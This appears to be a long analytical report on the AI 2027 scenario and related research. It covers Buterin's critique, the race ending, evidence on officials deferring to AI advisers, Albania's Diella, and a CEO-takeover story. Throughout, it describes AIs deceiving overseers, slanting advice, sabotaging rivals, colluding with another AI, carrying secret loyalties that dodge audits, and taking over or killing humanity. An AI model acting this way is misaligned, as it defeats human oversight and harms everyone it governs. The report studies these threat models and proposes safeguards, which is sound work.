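Its weakness is that a secret project might escape notice. A follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, admits substantial uncertainty about this. Scott Alexander is less worried about one version of the problem, a secret network of ordinary devices. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he writes that the largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model and still used specialised chips. It would take an estimated 5% to 10% of the world's phones and personal computers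 to train one leading model. These figures are reassuring about ordinary devices, but a hidden data centre is a more serious worry.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned whether one AI could become so dominant. In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, he argued that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He found this inconsistent with a world that has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

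He mainly challenged the biological attack in the race ending. He estimated that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also expected AI to help defenders find bugs in their software before attackers could. He wanted people to have a loyal AI running on their own devices to help them resist superhuman persuasion. This AI would be only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

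Such defences needn't be perfect. An AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

Kokotajlo, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), answered that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could build these defences in time, but there probably wouldn't be such a rival. He thought companies would have merged by then, and that a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. Tom Davidson disagreed in the same discussion. He thought a six-month lead mattered less if the physical infrastructure for a takeover took years to build, and he saw this as a reason not to combine everything into one project.

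Kokotajlo also objected that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can have a loyal analyst. The objection holds for the race ending but not for the slowdown ending, where America does learn how. A loyal analyst could exist in 2029, but somebody decided to give people an adviser that is dishonest on certain topics instead. Buterin's proposal might also have helped China in 2028. An independent AI, running on computers that DeepCent-2 didn't guard, might have told the Chinese leaders that their tests were worthless.

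Buterin thought that a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow dangerous AI, provided that armies couldn't exempt themselves. But he objected to relying on a single dominant AI, because nobody would have the means to resist it if it went wrong. He wrote that the slowdown ending never explains how humanity stops depending on "the continued alignment of one single superintelligent mind". Consensus-1 makes this dependence worse, because a single flaw could affect most of the advanced chips in both countries. Before the treaty, China's chips would at least have been outside Safer-4's control.

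Kokotajlo agreed that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned would be dangerous. He wants international control of AI development, which he said would be a dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another participant, Noah Weinberger, doubted that the Council could produce a binding treaty, because any of its five permanent members can veto one. The 2028 treaty avoids this problem because only two countries sign it. The world government of 2030 can't avoid it as easily if it is the real United Nations, because all five permanent members would have to ratify a change to the UN Charter.

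### Everyone else

Three of those five members are Russia, Britain and France, and *AI 2027* gives them almost no role. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" in early 2028. Some European leaders call for their own AI programme, but Europe isn't capable of it. The Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily. Two years later, all of them are joining the federation.

All three countries have nuclear weapons, which would still work even if another country had better AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain how America deals with these weapons. A superintelligence might find a way to disable the missiles or, more probably, to change the governments that own them. But an attempt to topple the Russian government would have to be almost certain to succeed, because one submarine that escaped could destroy several American cities. Buterin's point about partial failure applies more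 strongly to nuclear weapons than to air filters.

Other countries have a different kind of influence, because the treaty depends on making an enormous number of new chips. Taiwan's chip factories depend on machines that only one Dutch company can supply. The American government evidently knows it needs such partners. In November 2026 it agreed with eight of them to jointly protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

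When America and China begin converting the chip factories in August 2028, Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for a lot in return for their help, perhaps including seeing the treaty's full terms. They would have to ask quickly, because within a year or two the robots could probably build chip factories anywhere.

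## Governments that defer to AI advisers: AI 2027's race ending and the evidence

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and within a year an AI is effectively running much of the American government. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Neither AI is aligned, but nearly everyone comes to believe that Agent-5 is, and until 2030 people live under what looks like excellent government. The story explains how officials might gradually come to defer to an AI, and experiments and a few real cases give some idea of whether they would.

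### The adviser everyone needs

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it shows the committee what it could do with more freedom, such as developing very profitable products and helping the military win the arms race. The committee is jubilant and agrees to give it more. China, three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. The President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him why he would stop when America is winning.

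By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar. It works like the best employee anyone has ever had, at 100 times the speed, and users find it better company than other people. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. A few officials refuse, either on principle or because they can't be bothered, and lose out to rivals who use it.

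This competition explains the officials' behaviour better than gullibility does. A senator who distrusts Agent-5 can refuse to use it, but her opponent will then have better speeches and quicker answers, so she has to use it too to protect her career. Within a few months most senior officials trust Agent-5 as an adviser, and losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and their best friend at once.

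Agent-5 uses its position carefully, slanting its advice a little and arranging favours. It might tell an official that a certain senator is interested in some project, and that she might support his agenda if he worked with her on it. A good chief of staff does the same for one politician, but Agent-5 works for nearly all of them, so it is often on both sides of the bargains it suggests.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-5 could plausibly carry out a coup at this point. It prefers to wait, because people might still switch it off and it would lose almost nothing by delaying a few years. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Hardly anyone in the story notices, because every official still has the same job and legal powers.

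### Leaders who keep their offices

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy and controls all of OpenBrain's compute. It still asks permission for high-level decisions, and officials almost always grant it. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying drones and missiles and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It then promises that within months it can provide weapons that could resist all this. The commanders reluctantly take humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

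To build weapons faster, both governments set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. Agent-5 uses their phones and smart glasses to tell them in detail how to build each factory. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

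The zones matter politically because they let an AI come to run the economy without anyone deciding that it should. A government only has to suspend its rules in a few places for the sake of national defence, and the economy then grows where the rules are weakest. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, so governments create more around the world. The idea wins support easily because the early investors are trillionaires by then.

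In 2029 America and China agree to end the arms race. The AIs propose the main term, that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose programmed goal is for both nations and everyone else to flourish. America replaces Agent-5 in a public ceremony under international monitoring, and China does the same with its own AI. In the slowdown ending, an AI with the same name enforces a treaty while other AIs continue to give advice, but in the race ending Consensus-1 replaces both advisers. It is actually a compromise between two misaligned AIs, and once it is in place neither government can get advice from a powerful AI with different goals.

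People now realise that they are obsolete. Presidents and managers only pretend to do their jobs, and most other people live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows that humans would lose if the AIs turned on them, but people trust the AIs more with each week that this doesn't happen. Early in 2030 the robots need the land where people live. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into it, and a few months later it kills almost everyone.

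### The same country twice

Kokotajlo and colleagues use nearly the same words to describe America in the race ending (mid-2028) and the slowdown ending (October 2028), changing mainly the AI's name.

| What people can see | Race ending, under Agent-5 and then Consensus-1 | Slowdown ending, under Safer-4 and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | The AI manages them "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced" | The AI manages them "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced" |
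| Politicians who take the AI's advice | They show "an uncharacteristic generosity" to people who lose out | They show "an uncharacteristic generosity" to people who lose out |
| The economy | "GDP growth is stratospheric" and tax revenue keeps up | "GDP growth is stratospheric" and tax revenue keeps up |
| New medicines | They arrive weekly, and regulators approve them faster than ever, though still "excruciatingly" slowly | They arrive weekly, and AI helps regulators approve them faster than ever |
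| Relations with China | A deal ends the arms race in 2029 | A treaty slows the arms race in 2028 |
| Life by the end of 2029 | No poverty, cures for most diseases, a basic income and superb entertainment | No poverty, cures for many diseases, a basic income and superb entertainment |

The small differences wouldn't help a citizen much, because she lives in only one of these countries and can't compare how quickly regulators approve medicines in each.

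The official reassurances in the two endings are also alike. After the vote in October 2027, OpenBrain says in the race ending that it is adding safety measures, and in the slowdown ending the President and the chief executive say they are taking safety very seriously. Before Agent-5's public release, a safety case correctly shows that it would always refuse malicious requests, but doesn't establish whether it has plans of its own.

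In the slowdown ending, the presidential candidates argue in public about who controls the AIs, while politics in the race ending has become friendlier and less partisan by the end of 2027. A citizen might take this calm as a bad sign, but she would also expect some calm if the government were doing well.

### Why good results prove so little

An aligned AI would govern well because it was instructed to, and a misaligned AI would also govern well, but only while it needed people's trust. Good governance during that time therefore doesn't help someone tell which kind of AI they have, since evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation.

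Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose a citizen is 70% sure that her government's AI is aligned. She expects an aligned AI to govern well, and she thinks a misaligned one would too, with a 1% chance each month of giving itself away. The chance that a misaligned AI would still look fine after two years is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. After two years of good government, her confidence that the AI is aligned should therefore be

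0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.79) ≈ 0.75.

Her confidence that the AI is aligned has risen by only five percentage points. Her neighbour also starts at 70%, but thinks a misaligned AI would have a 20% chance each month of revealing itself. After the same two years, he should be 99.8% sure that the AI is aligned. More good government won't settle their disagreement, because it is about how careful a misaligned AI would be.

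Most people in the race ending reason like the neighbour. AI safety researchers predicted disasters that didn't happen, so people now joke about them, and some of the researchers admit they were wrong. Others point out that superintelligent AIs wrote the arguments for trusting superintelligent AIs. Their friends reply that the arguments are convincing and nothing bad has happened so far. Even suspicious people often become less wary after long conversations with Agent-5, which is lovable and wise.

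Citizens would also struggle to check the good results for themselves. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which people make demands, institutions turn these into decisions, and the results come back in a form that people can understand and contest. Agent-5 has a part in every stage, since it talks to the voters, advises the politicians and manages much of what they decide. Officials who wanted to check the results would probably ask Agent-5, even if it had slightly misdescribed them.

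Better evidence would come from how the AI was built and what it was like when it was less capable. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers get such evidence by questioning copies of Agent-4 and reading the first Safer models' reasoning. Citizens can't do this themselves, so they depend on inspectors they have some reason to trust, and the inspectors have to do their work before the AI becomes too capable to examine.

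The story assumes that Agent-5 and then Consensus-1 never reveal their real goals between late 2027 and mid-2030, even though the public uses Agent-5 from 2028. That may be too much to expect of any AI, and if so, the neighbour's figure is more accurate. But nobody could tell from the AIs' record in office, because it would look the same either way until the first mistake.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

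Officials in the race ending follow Agent-5 partly because it is so persuasive. The largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots suggest that ordinary models are already moderately persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 language models that was trying to change their minds. The statements covered 707 issues.

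The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, a little over a third of the effect remained.

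The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, so fact-checkers can challenge this kind of persuasion. Agent-5 might be able to persuade people without making false claims. An adviser that knew enough could probably find true facts in favour of almost any policy and omit the facts against it.

A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts. The limit to text matters for politics, because people also persuade each other in person, over years, and through favours and friendships.

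These results don't directly show how much an AI could influence a government. The participants in the British experiments were members of the public who had agreed to a short conversation, often about an issue they had no reason to care about. A minister has advisers, a party and opponents who will attack a bad decision, so ten minutes with a chatbot would probably move her less. But officials in the race ending talk to a far more capable AI for hours a day over many months, and no experiment has tested anything close to that. The experiments also measured opinions on single issues, and someone could change her mind about rail fares after talking to a chatbot without becoming more willing to let the chatbot set fares.

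### The Habermas Machine

An earlier experiment gave AI a more modest political role. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group first write their opinions on a divisive question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express their shared views, and a second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The group sees the drafts likely to rank highest, the members criticise the winner, and the language model revises it.

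The researchers tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before.

Newer language models would probably write better statements than those of 2024. The design is still interesting because it leaves the decision with the group. The AI never recommends a policy, and the members can reject anything it writes. The 56% preference therefore shows that many people will accept an AI as a mediator, which is much less than accepting it as a ruler.

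Christopher Summerfield, one of the Habermas Machine's researchers, also worked on the British persuasion experiments published the next year. The two projects concern related skills. A system that can predict which wording a divided group will accept could help the group express its own view, or help a government persuade the group to accept a view the government has already chosen. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the range of ideas people express in public may gradually narrow if many groups rely on similarly trained models.

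### Following advice that is wrong

Officials are right to follow good advice, but they may also follow bad advice, as experts often have in experiments outside politics.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to about 46%.

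Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, 84% of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those who used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked better and faster than those who didn't, so they had good reason to rely on it in general.

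Research on government is more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They gave participants the same advice but attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, including in the third experiment, which tested civil servants.

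That third experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. Officials in the race ending have no such scandal to make them wary, because nothing visibly goes wrong. The Dutch experiment also tested only whether people treat an algorithm differently from an expert. If officials defer to experts, they could defer just as much to an AI, and one AI can advise every office at once.

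All these advisers were much less capable than Agent-5, and people have better reasons to defer to a more capable adviser. Suppose an official would decide 80 cases out of 100 correctly by herself, and an AI would get 95 right. If she can't tell which five of its answers are wrong, she should follow it every time. An aligned AI's five errors would presumably have no common purpose, but a misaligned AI could advise her honestly in 95 cases and use the other five to increase its own power. Both AIs would have the same score, so she would seem to have equally good reason to trust either.

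The experiments on radiologists and consultants don't test for this, because the errors in them had no purpose, but they do show how often people miss errors. An official might well miss flaws in a superintelligent adviser's advice more often, since the flaws would be harder to spot and the adviser would have more past successes to reassure her.

### Trusting AI more than politicians

Some people tell pollsters they would welcome an AI in government. In 2021 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm that had access to their data. Among respondents, 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese people supported the idea, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons opposed it.

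That was before ChatGPT, when few of the respondents can have had a real conversation with an AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, has since run Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys that each question about a thousand people from dozens of countries. In 2025 the group found that people tended to trust their chatbots more than their elected representatives. They also tended to trust the chatbots more than the companies that make them, even though those companies can change what the chatbots say.

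Such answers may mostly reflect a low opinion of politicians. Respondents who say an algorithm would do better than their representative don't have to live with the algorithm. The race ending also doesn't depend on voters wanting an AI government. No politician in it proposes one, and the public only has to be content with the results.

### Ministers who ask chatbots

Evidence about senior officials is thinner. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He might ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson didn't give the chatbots sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI in Sweden, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT".

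Kristersson was using the chatbots as a well-read aide, and asking them for the opposite view is one of the better ways to use them. Deferring to them would mean following their advice, and the case doesn't show how often he did that. But it shows how easily a leader can start consulting AI regularly. He needed no law or budget to do it, and the public found out only because he mentioned it in an interview.

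Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The questions were harmless, but their release is a useful precedent for letting the public see what officials ask AI. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, only the Oversight Committee and its staff can read such questions.

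Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that a government gives up some authority over values when it builds AI into public services, even if the AI is well aligned. The developer chose the model's rules and values, so some of that authority passes from elected officials to the company. A prime minister who only wants a second opinion gives up very little of this authority, but the company's choices would have far more effect if every minister asked the same model.

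### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest, at least in name. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal, helping people find public services. On 11 September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the world's first virtual minister. He promised that public tenders, the contracts governments award to companies, would become "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). A week later Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. Opposition members banged their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

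A decree of 19 September made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. It also traced the idea back to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber started a petition to put a virtual assistant on the ballot for president.

Shehu found that Diella was technically still a chatbot in February 2026. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. In August the government said Diella's decisions would be auditable but still hadn't fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

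Analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable assessment in December 2025, writing that Diella had made decisions on public contracts more efficient and impartial, according to the news site Charter97 (2026). They still called Albania's overall compliance with European Union standards in this area "problematic". Diella is a chatbot with no known part in awarding contracts, so it is hard to see how it could have improved those decisions, and the claim needs evidence about particular tenders.

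Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes, IntelliNews reports. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money. The contract to develop Diella isn't among the suspect tenders, and as of August nobody had been indicted. The case still shows a difficulty with using AI to remove human corruption. People have to build the AI, supply its data and decide what it may see, and they may be corrupt themselves, as prosecutors allege of senior officials at this agency.

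Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing for €1 million. She says she agreed to their use only for a chatbot on the portal, and only for one year. The government denies wrongdoing. *Albania's AI-generated minister*, an article for the Lowy Institute, describes a worry in neighbouring countries that politicians could blame avatars like Diella for unpopular decisions. The decree should make that harder in Albania because it names Rama as the person responsible.

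At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama described Diella, a chatbot on a government website, more modestly. He said Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees concerning Diella. They argued that the government had created a new ministry and given it powers with no basis in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), it found that the lawmakers had no standing to bring such a case and that the provisions had no independent legal effect to review. In the summary given by Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën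 e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court reasoned that the decrees create no new ministry.

The judges also set out the principle that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. On this view, Diella can be called a minister because the title gives it no power.

The principle is sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped Agent-5, because nobody in the race ending gives an AI a title or transfers a public power to one. The President, the generals and the members of Congress keep all their powers and use them as Agent-5 suggests, so a court that looked only at the law would find nothing wrong. Albania's AI, by contrast, has a title but, as far as anyone can show, no influence over decisions.

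Rules aimed at deference would have to address what officials do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend keeping records of decisions and buying AI from more than one supplier. Good records would let a court or a journalist count how often a ministry departs from its AI's advice. A figure close to zero would show that the ministry was no longer much of a check on the AI, though it wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since the advice might be excellent.

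A second supplier would help only if its AI had some reason to warn people. In the race ending, early in 2028, China's DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. It then makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans on both sides.

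## One person in command: the company chief who rules quietly

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, members of the Oversight Committee can read one another's conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard for any of them to seize power alone. But the committee agrees to this only late in 2027. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 21 October 2025) describes what might happen if OpenBrain's chief executive had already moved to seize power in August 2027.

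The company chief gives the company's AIs a secret loyalty, so that they serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Kastner considers this story about as likely as a few others. Assuming AIs don't take over by themselves, his team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world range from 2% to 20%. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% would halve those figures to get an overall estimate.

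### What the scenario assumes

Kastner assumes that OpenBrain solves alignment in time. He also assumes that checking an AI's goals is harder than setting them, so nobody discovers the plot. He admits that these assumptions are in tension, because it is unclear how anyone could be sure of setting goals they can't check. Perhaps OpenBrain has a training method that worked on every model its researchers understood, and trusts it to work on the next one. Kastner says this combination of views is fairly common at the leading AI companies. Safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment, and he thinks the first assumption might well be false.

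His scenario also requires one company to be well ahead of its rivals (by three to six months in the story) and its chief executive to be hungry for power. He leaves readers to judge how likely such a chief executive is. OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously. In an email that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever wrote that he and others feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". He then warned against a structure that would let the email's recipient become a dictator too.

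### The quiet takeover

In July 2027 the chief executive sees superintelligence coming and expects the government to panic. He thinks it might nationalise OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or misuse the company's AIs for political ends. He wants cures for cancer and perhaps immortality for everyone, but he also likes being in control.

He can't do the technical work himself, and he wouldn't be comfortable asking an engineer for something close to treason. But he has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. In August he tells it to make OpenBrain's next models secretly loyal to him. A few submissive employees unknowingly help. He hasn't decided whether to use the loyal AIs, but he wants the option before the government steps in.

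The President soon creates the Oversight Committee by executive order. The chief executive becomes one voter among several and loses his special access, so he formally has much less power. But Agent-4 serves him, and it builds Agent-5 to do the same. When other committee members consider taking more power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

In early 2028 the government merges the rival companies' projects into OpenBrain's, as in the slowdown ending, but this time Agent-5 has lobbied for it. The rival chief executives distrust their new partner and demand that their own AIs examine Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. The government allows this, and the tests find nothing. The rivals still aren't convinced, but officials attribute their doubts to envy, which is partly true.

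By the end of the year, nearly every ambitious person takes advice from Agent-5. It gives the chief executive and his allies better advice than it gives anyone else, and sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or writes the code for them, and promotes flattering stories about him. One of his allies wins the presidency and appoints the chief executive as a special adviser. The chief executive then gradually replaces the President's other advisers with his own loyalists.

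American institutions keep their outward form. Chinese diplomats settle matters with the company's chief executive, and then the two countries' presidents meet to shake hands. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down when he urges it to. People joke about who is really in charge, and eventually take his rule for granted. He ends up controlling at least America's share of space, while the public enjoys peace, prosperity and new medicines. Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could be far crueller.

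Kastner compares the chief executive to a shogun beside a powerless emperor. Shoguns ruled Japan this way, with interruptions, from the late twelfth century until 1868, when their opponents rallied around the emperor and ended the system. The chief executive's opponents might rally around a powerless President or Congress in the same way, but they would have to organise without Agent-5 finding out.

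### Why coups used to need so many people

Kastner draws heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). All three also commented on his draft, so his story isn't independent support for their analysis.

Like Amodei, they worry that a plotter with AI could do without the widespread cooperation that earlier plotters needed. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. A special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Clerks and engineers can also obstruct a coup by working slowly or talking to a journalist. If each person in a plot had a 5% chance of giving it away, a plot of 50 would stay secret about 8% of the time, and a plot of three about 86%.

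Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could help a small group, or even one person, do without all those people.

| Risk factor | How it helps a plotter | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | A president or general replaces people who might refuse orders with AIs that won't | Rules against using AI to seize power, which developers enforce in the AIs themselves, and principles for how governments use AI |
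| Secret loyalties | AIs pass their security tests and go to work in the army or government, but serve someone else | Audits for hidden loyalties |
| Exclusive access | A few insiders have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons | Sharing the best AIs with several groups, and closer government oversight of the companies |

They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter who controlled one supplier would then control only part of the army's AI. In Kastner's story, the government merges the companies to stay ahead of China and so gives up this protection just when it needs it.

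An AI that is very good at hacking or designing weapons is dangerous to share widely. Giving it to Congress, the courts and a few independent auditors would be safer than giving it to the public, and might be enough.

### Taking power openly

A plotter who already holds high office may not need AIs that are secretly loyal to him. In Appendix R of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a president could replace subordinates with openly loyal AIs. Where the law requires a human, he could appoint the most loyal person he can find and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. The whole executive branch might then work for his political agenda. The country might end up with a superficial democracy in which AIs fake the elections, or manipulate public opinion so well that they don't have to. The president could replace even the loyalists who helped him.

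Kokotajlo and colleagues also explain how open authority can turn into secret authority. If the Spec tells AIs to follow the chief executive's orders, he can order them to make the next generation loyal to him personally. They think this would probably not even be illegal. They compare it to an executive changing the hiring rules to favour loyalists, except that AIs could be more consistently loyal than any person.

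### Rivals, staff and auditors

In the LessWrong discussion of the scenario, one reader doubted that slightly biased advice and news feeds could put anyone in power. The reader guessed that such subtle manipulation would multiply the chief executive's odds of coming to rule by ten at most. That would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1%. It would raise a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, to odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. But the reader pointed out that the original 10% would be alarming enough without any secret loyalty.

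The same reader expected the people losing power to notice that something was wrong, and thought TikTok could never have gotten a much more pro-Beijing candidate elected. Kastner answered that Agent-5 could adapt its influence to each person, and that the chief executive starts with power and prestige. The reader later accepted that the plan would probably work if Agent-5 were wildly superhuman at politics, as it is in *AI 2027*. They therefore disagree mainly about how soon an AI could be that good. If Tadepalli is right that political skill will come later than research skill, rivals will have more time to notice.

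Staff and outside auditors might find the loyalty by testing the AIs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation alone, and 58% with the best additional tool. Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best methods of questioning it.

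*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model from outside mostly missed its loyalty to a particular politician, but checking the training data could find it. In Kastner's story, the rival companies examine Agent-5 only after OpenBrain has built it. An inspector inside OpenBrain in August, with access to the training data, would have had a better chance of finding a secret loyalty.

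Both experiments used models far less capable than Agent-5. More capable auditors would presumably find more, but a more capable AI would also be better at hiding. In the story, the rivals' audit fails largely because their AIs are weaker than the one they test. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a version with two or three equally capable companies. In that version, the rivals' AIs might find the loyalty, and the government would have less reason to ignore them.

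### A government that arrives late

Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge of superintelligence before a company could misuse it. In Kastner's story, the government takes charge a few months too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a reason to expect such delays: governments have little oversight of the AIs companies use internally. This lets plotters work quickly and in secret.

Governments might become suspicious of an AI company earlier than Kastner expects, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But excluding a supplier doesn't reveal what its chief executive is doing inside the company, and the next supplier's chief executive may be worse.

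Kastner thinks that an appropriately concerned government could prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. He would start with early transparency about what AI companies are doing. By the time AIs can hide their goals, he wants every employee to be under oversight that even the chief executive can't tamper with. All sufficiently powerful AIs, including those that only the company uses, might have to follow the Spec, so nobody would have a private model that never refuses. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole security system.

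He is probably right that this is easier. A human plotter has to get permissions and avoid colleagues, and institutions have long experience guarding against insiders. Banks, for instance, often require two people to open a vault. But OpenBrain neglects security because it would slow research, and a real company in a race would have the same motive. Kastner thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if alignment requires a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would then watch the company more closely.

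More government control could also help a president who wanted to stage a coup himself. Davidson and colleagues therefore want both limits on how officials use AI and more oversight of companies.

### Human soldiers and robot soldiers

Kokotajlo and colleagues find a military coup the easiest kind of power grab to imagine. It becomes possible once an army of drones and robots is stronger than the human army. Armed forces usually test new equipment for years before adopting it, so they might not have such a robot army until long after the first superintelligence.

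Kastner's chief executive can take power without waiting for the robots. An earlier version ended in a military coup, but Kastner decided that an AI capable of defeating the human army could probably take power more gently. In the published version, the military is reluctant to rely on Agent-5 and asks it only to develop narrower AIs for weapons. Agent-5 hides flaws in these AIs that the Pentagon fails to detect, but the chief executive never has to use the flaws.

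Slow adoption would still help if someone discovered the plot. While most soldiers are human, a president could have the chief executive arrested. Once the loyal AIs control the weapons, there might be nobody able to carry out the order.

### Orders an AI might refuse

If the AIs that took over the soldiers' and clerks' work followed the law, as Aschenbrenner wanted, they could still refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this as a general duty in *Law-Following AI*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal as requiring AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues build on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable for it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly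 concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for except where this would break the law.

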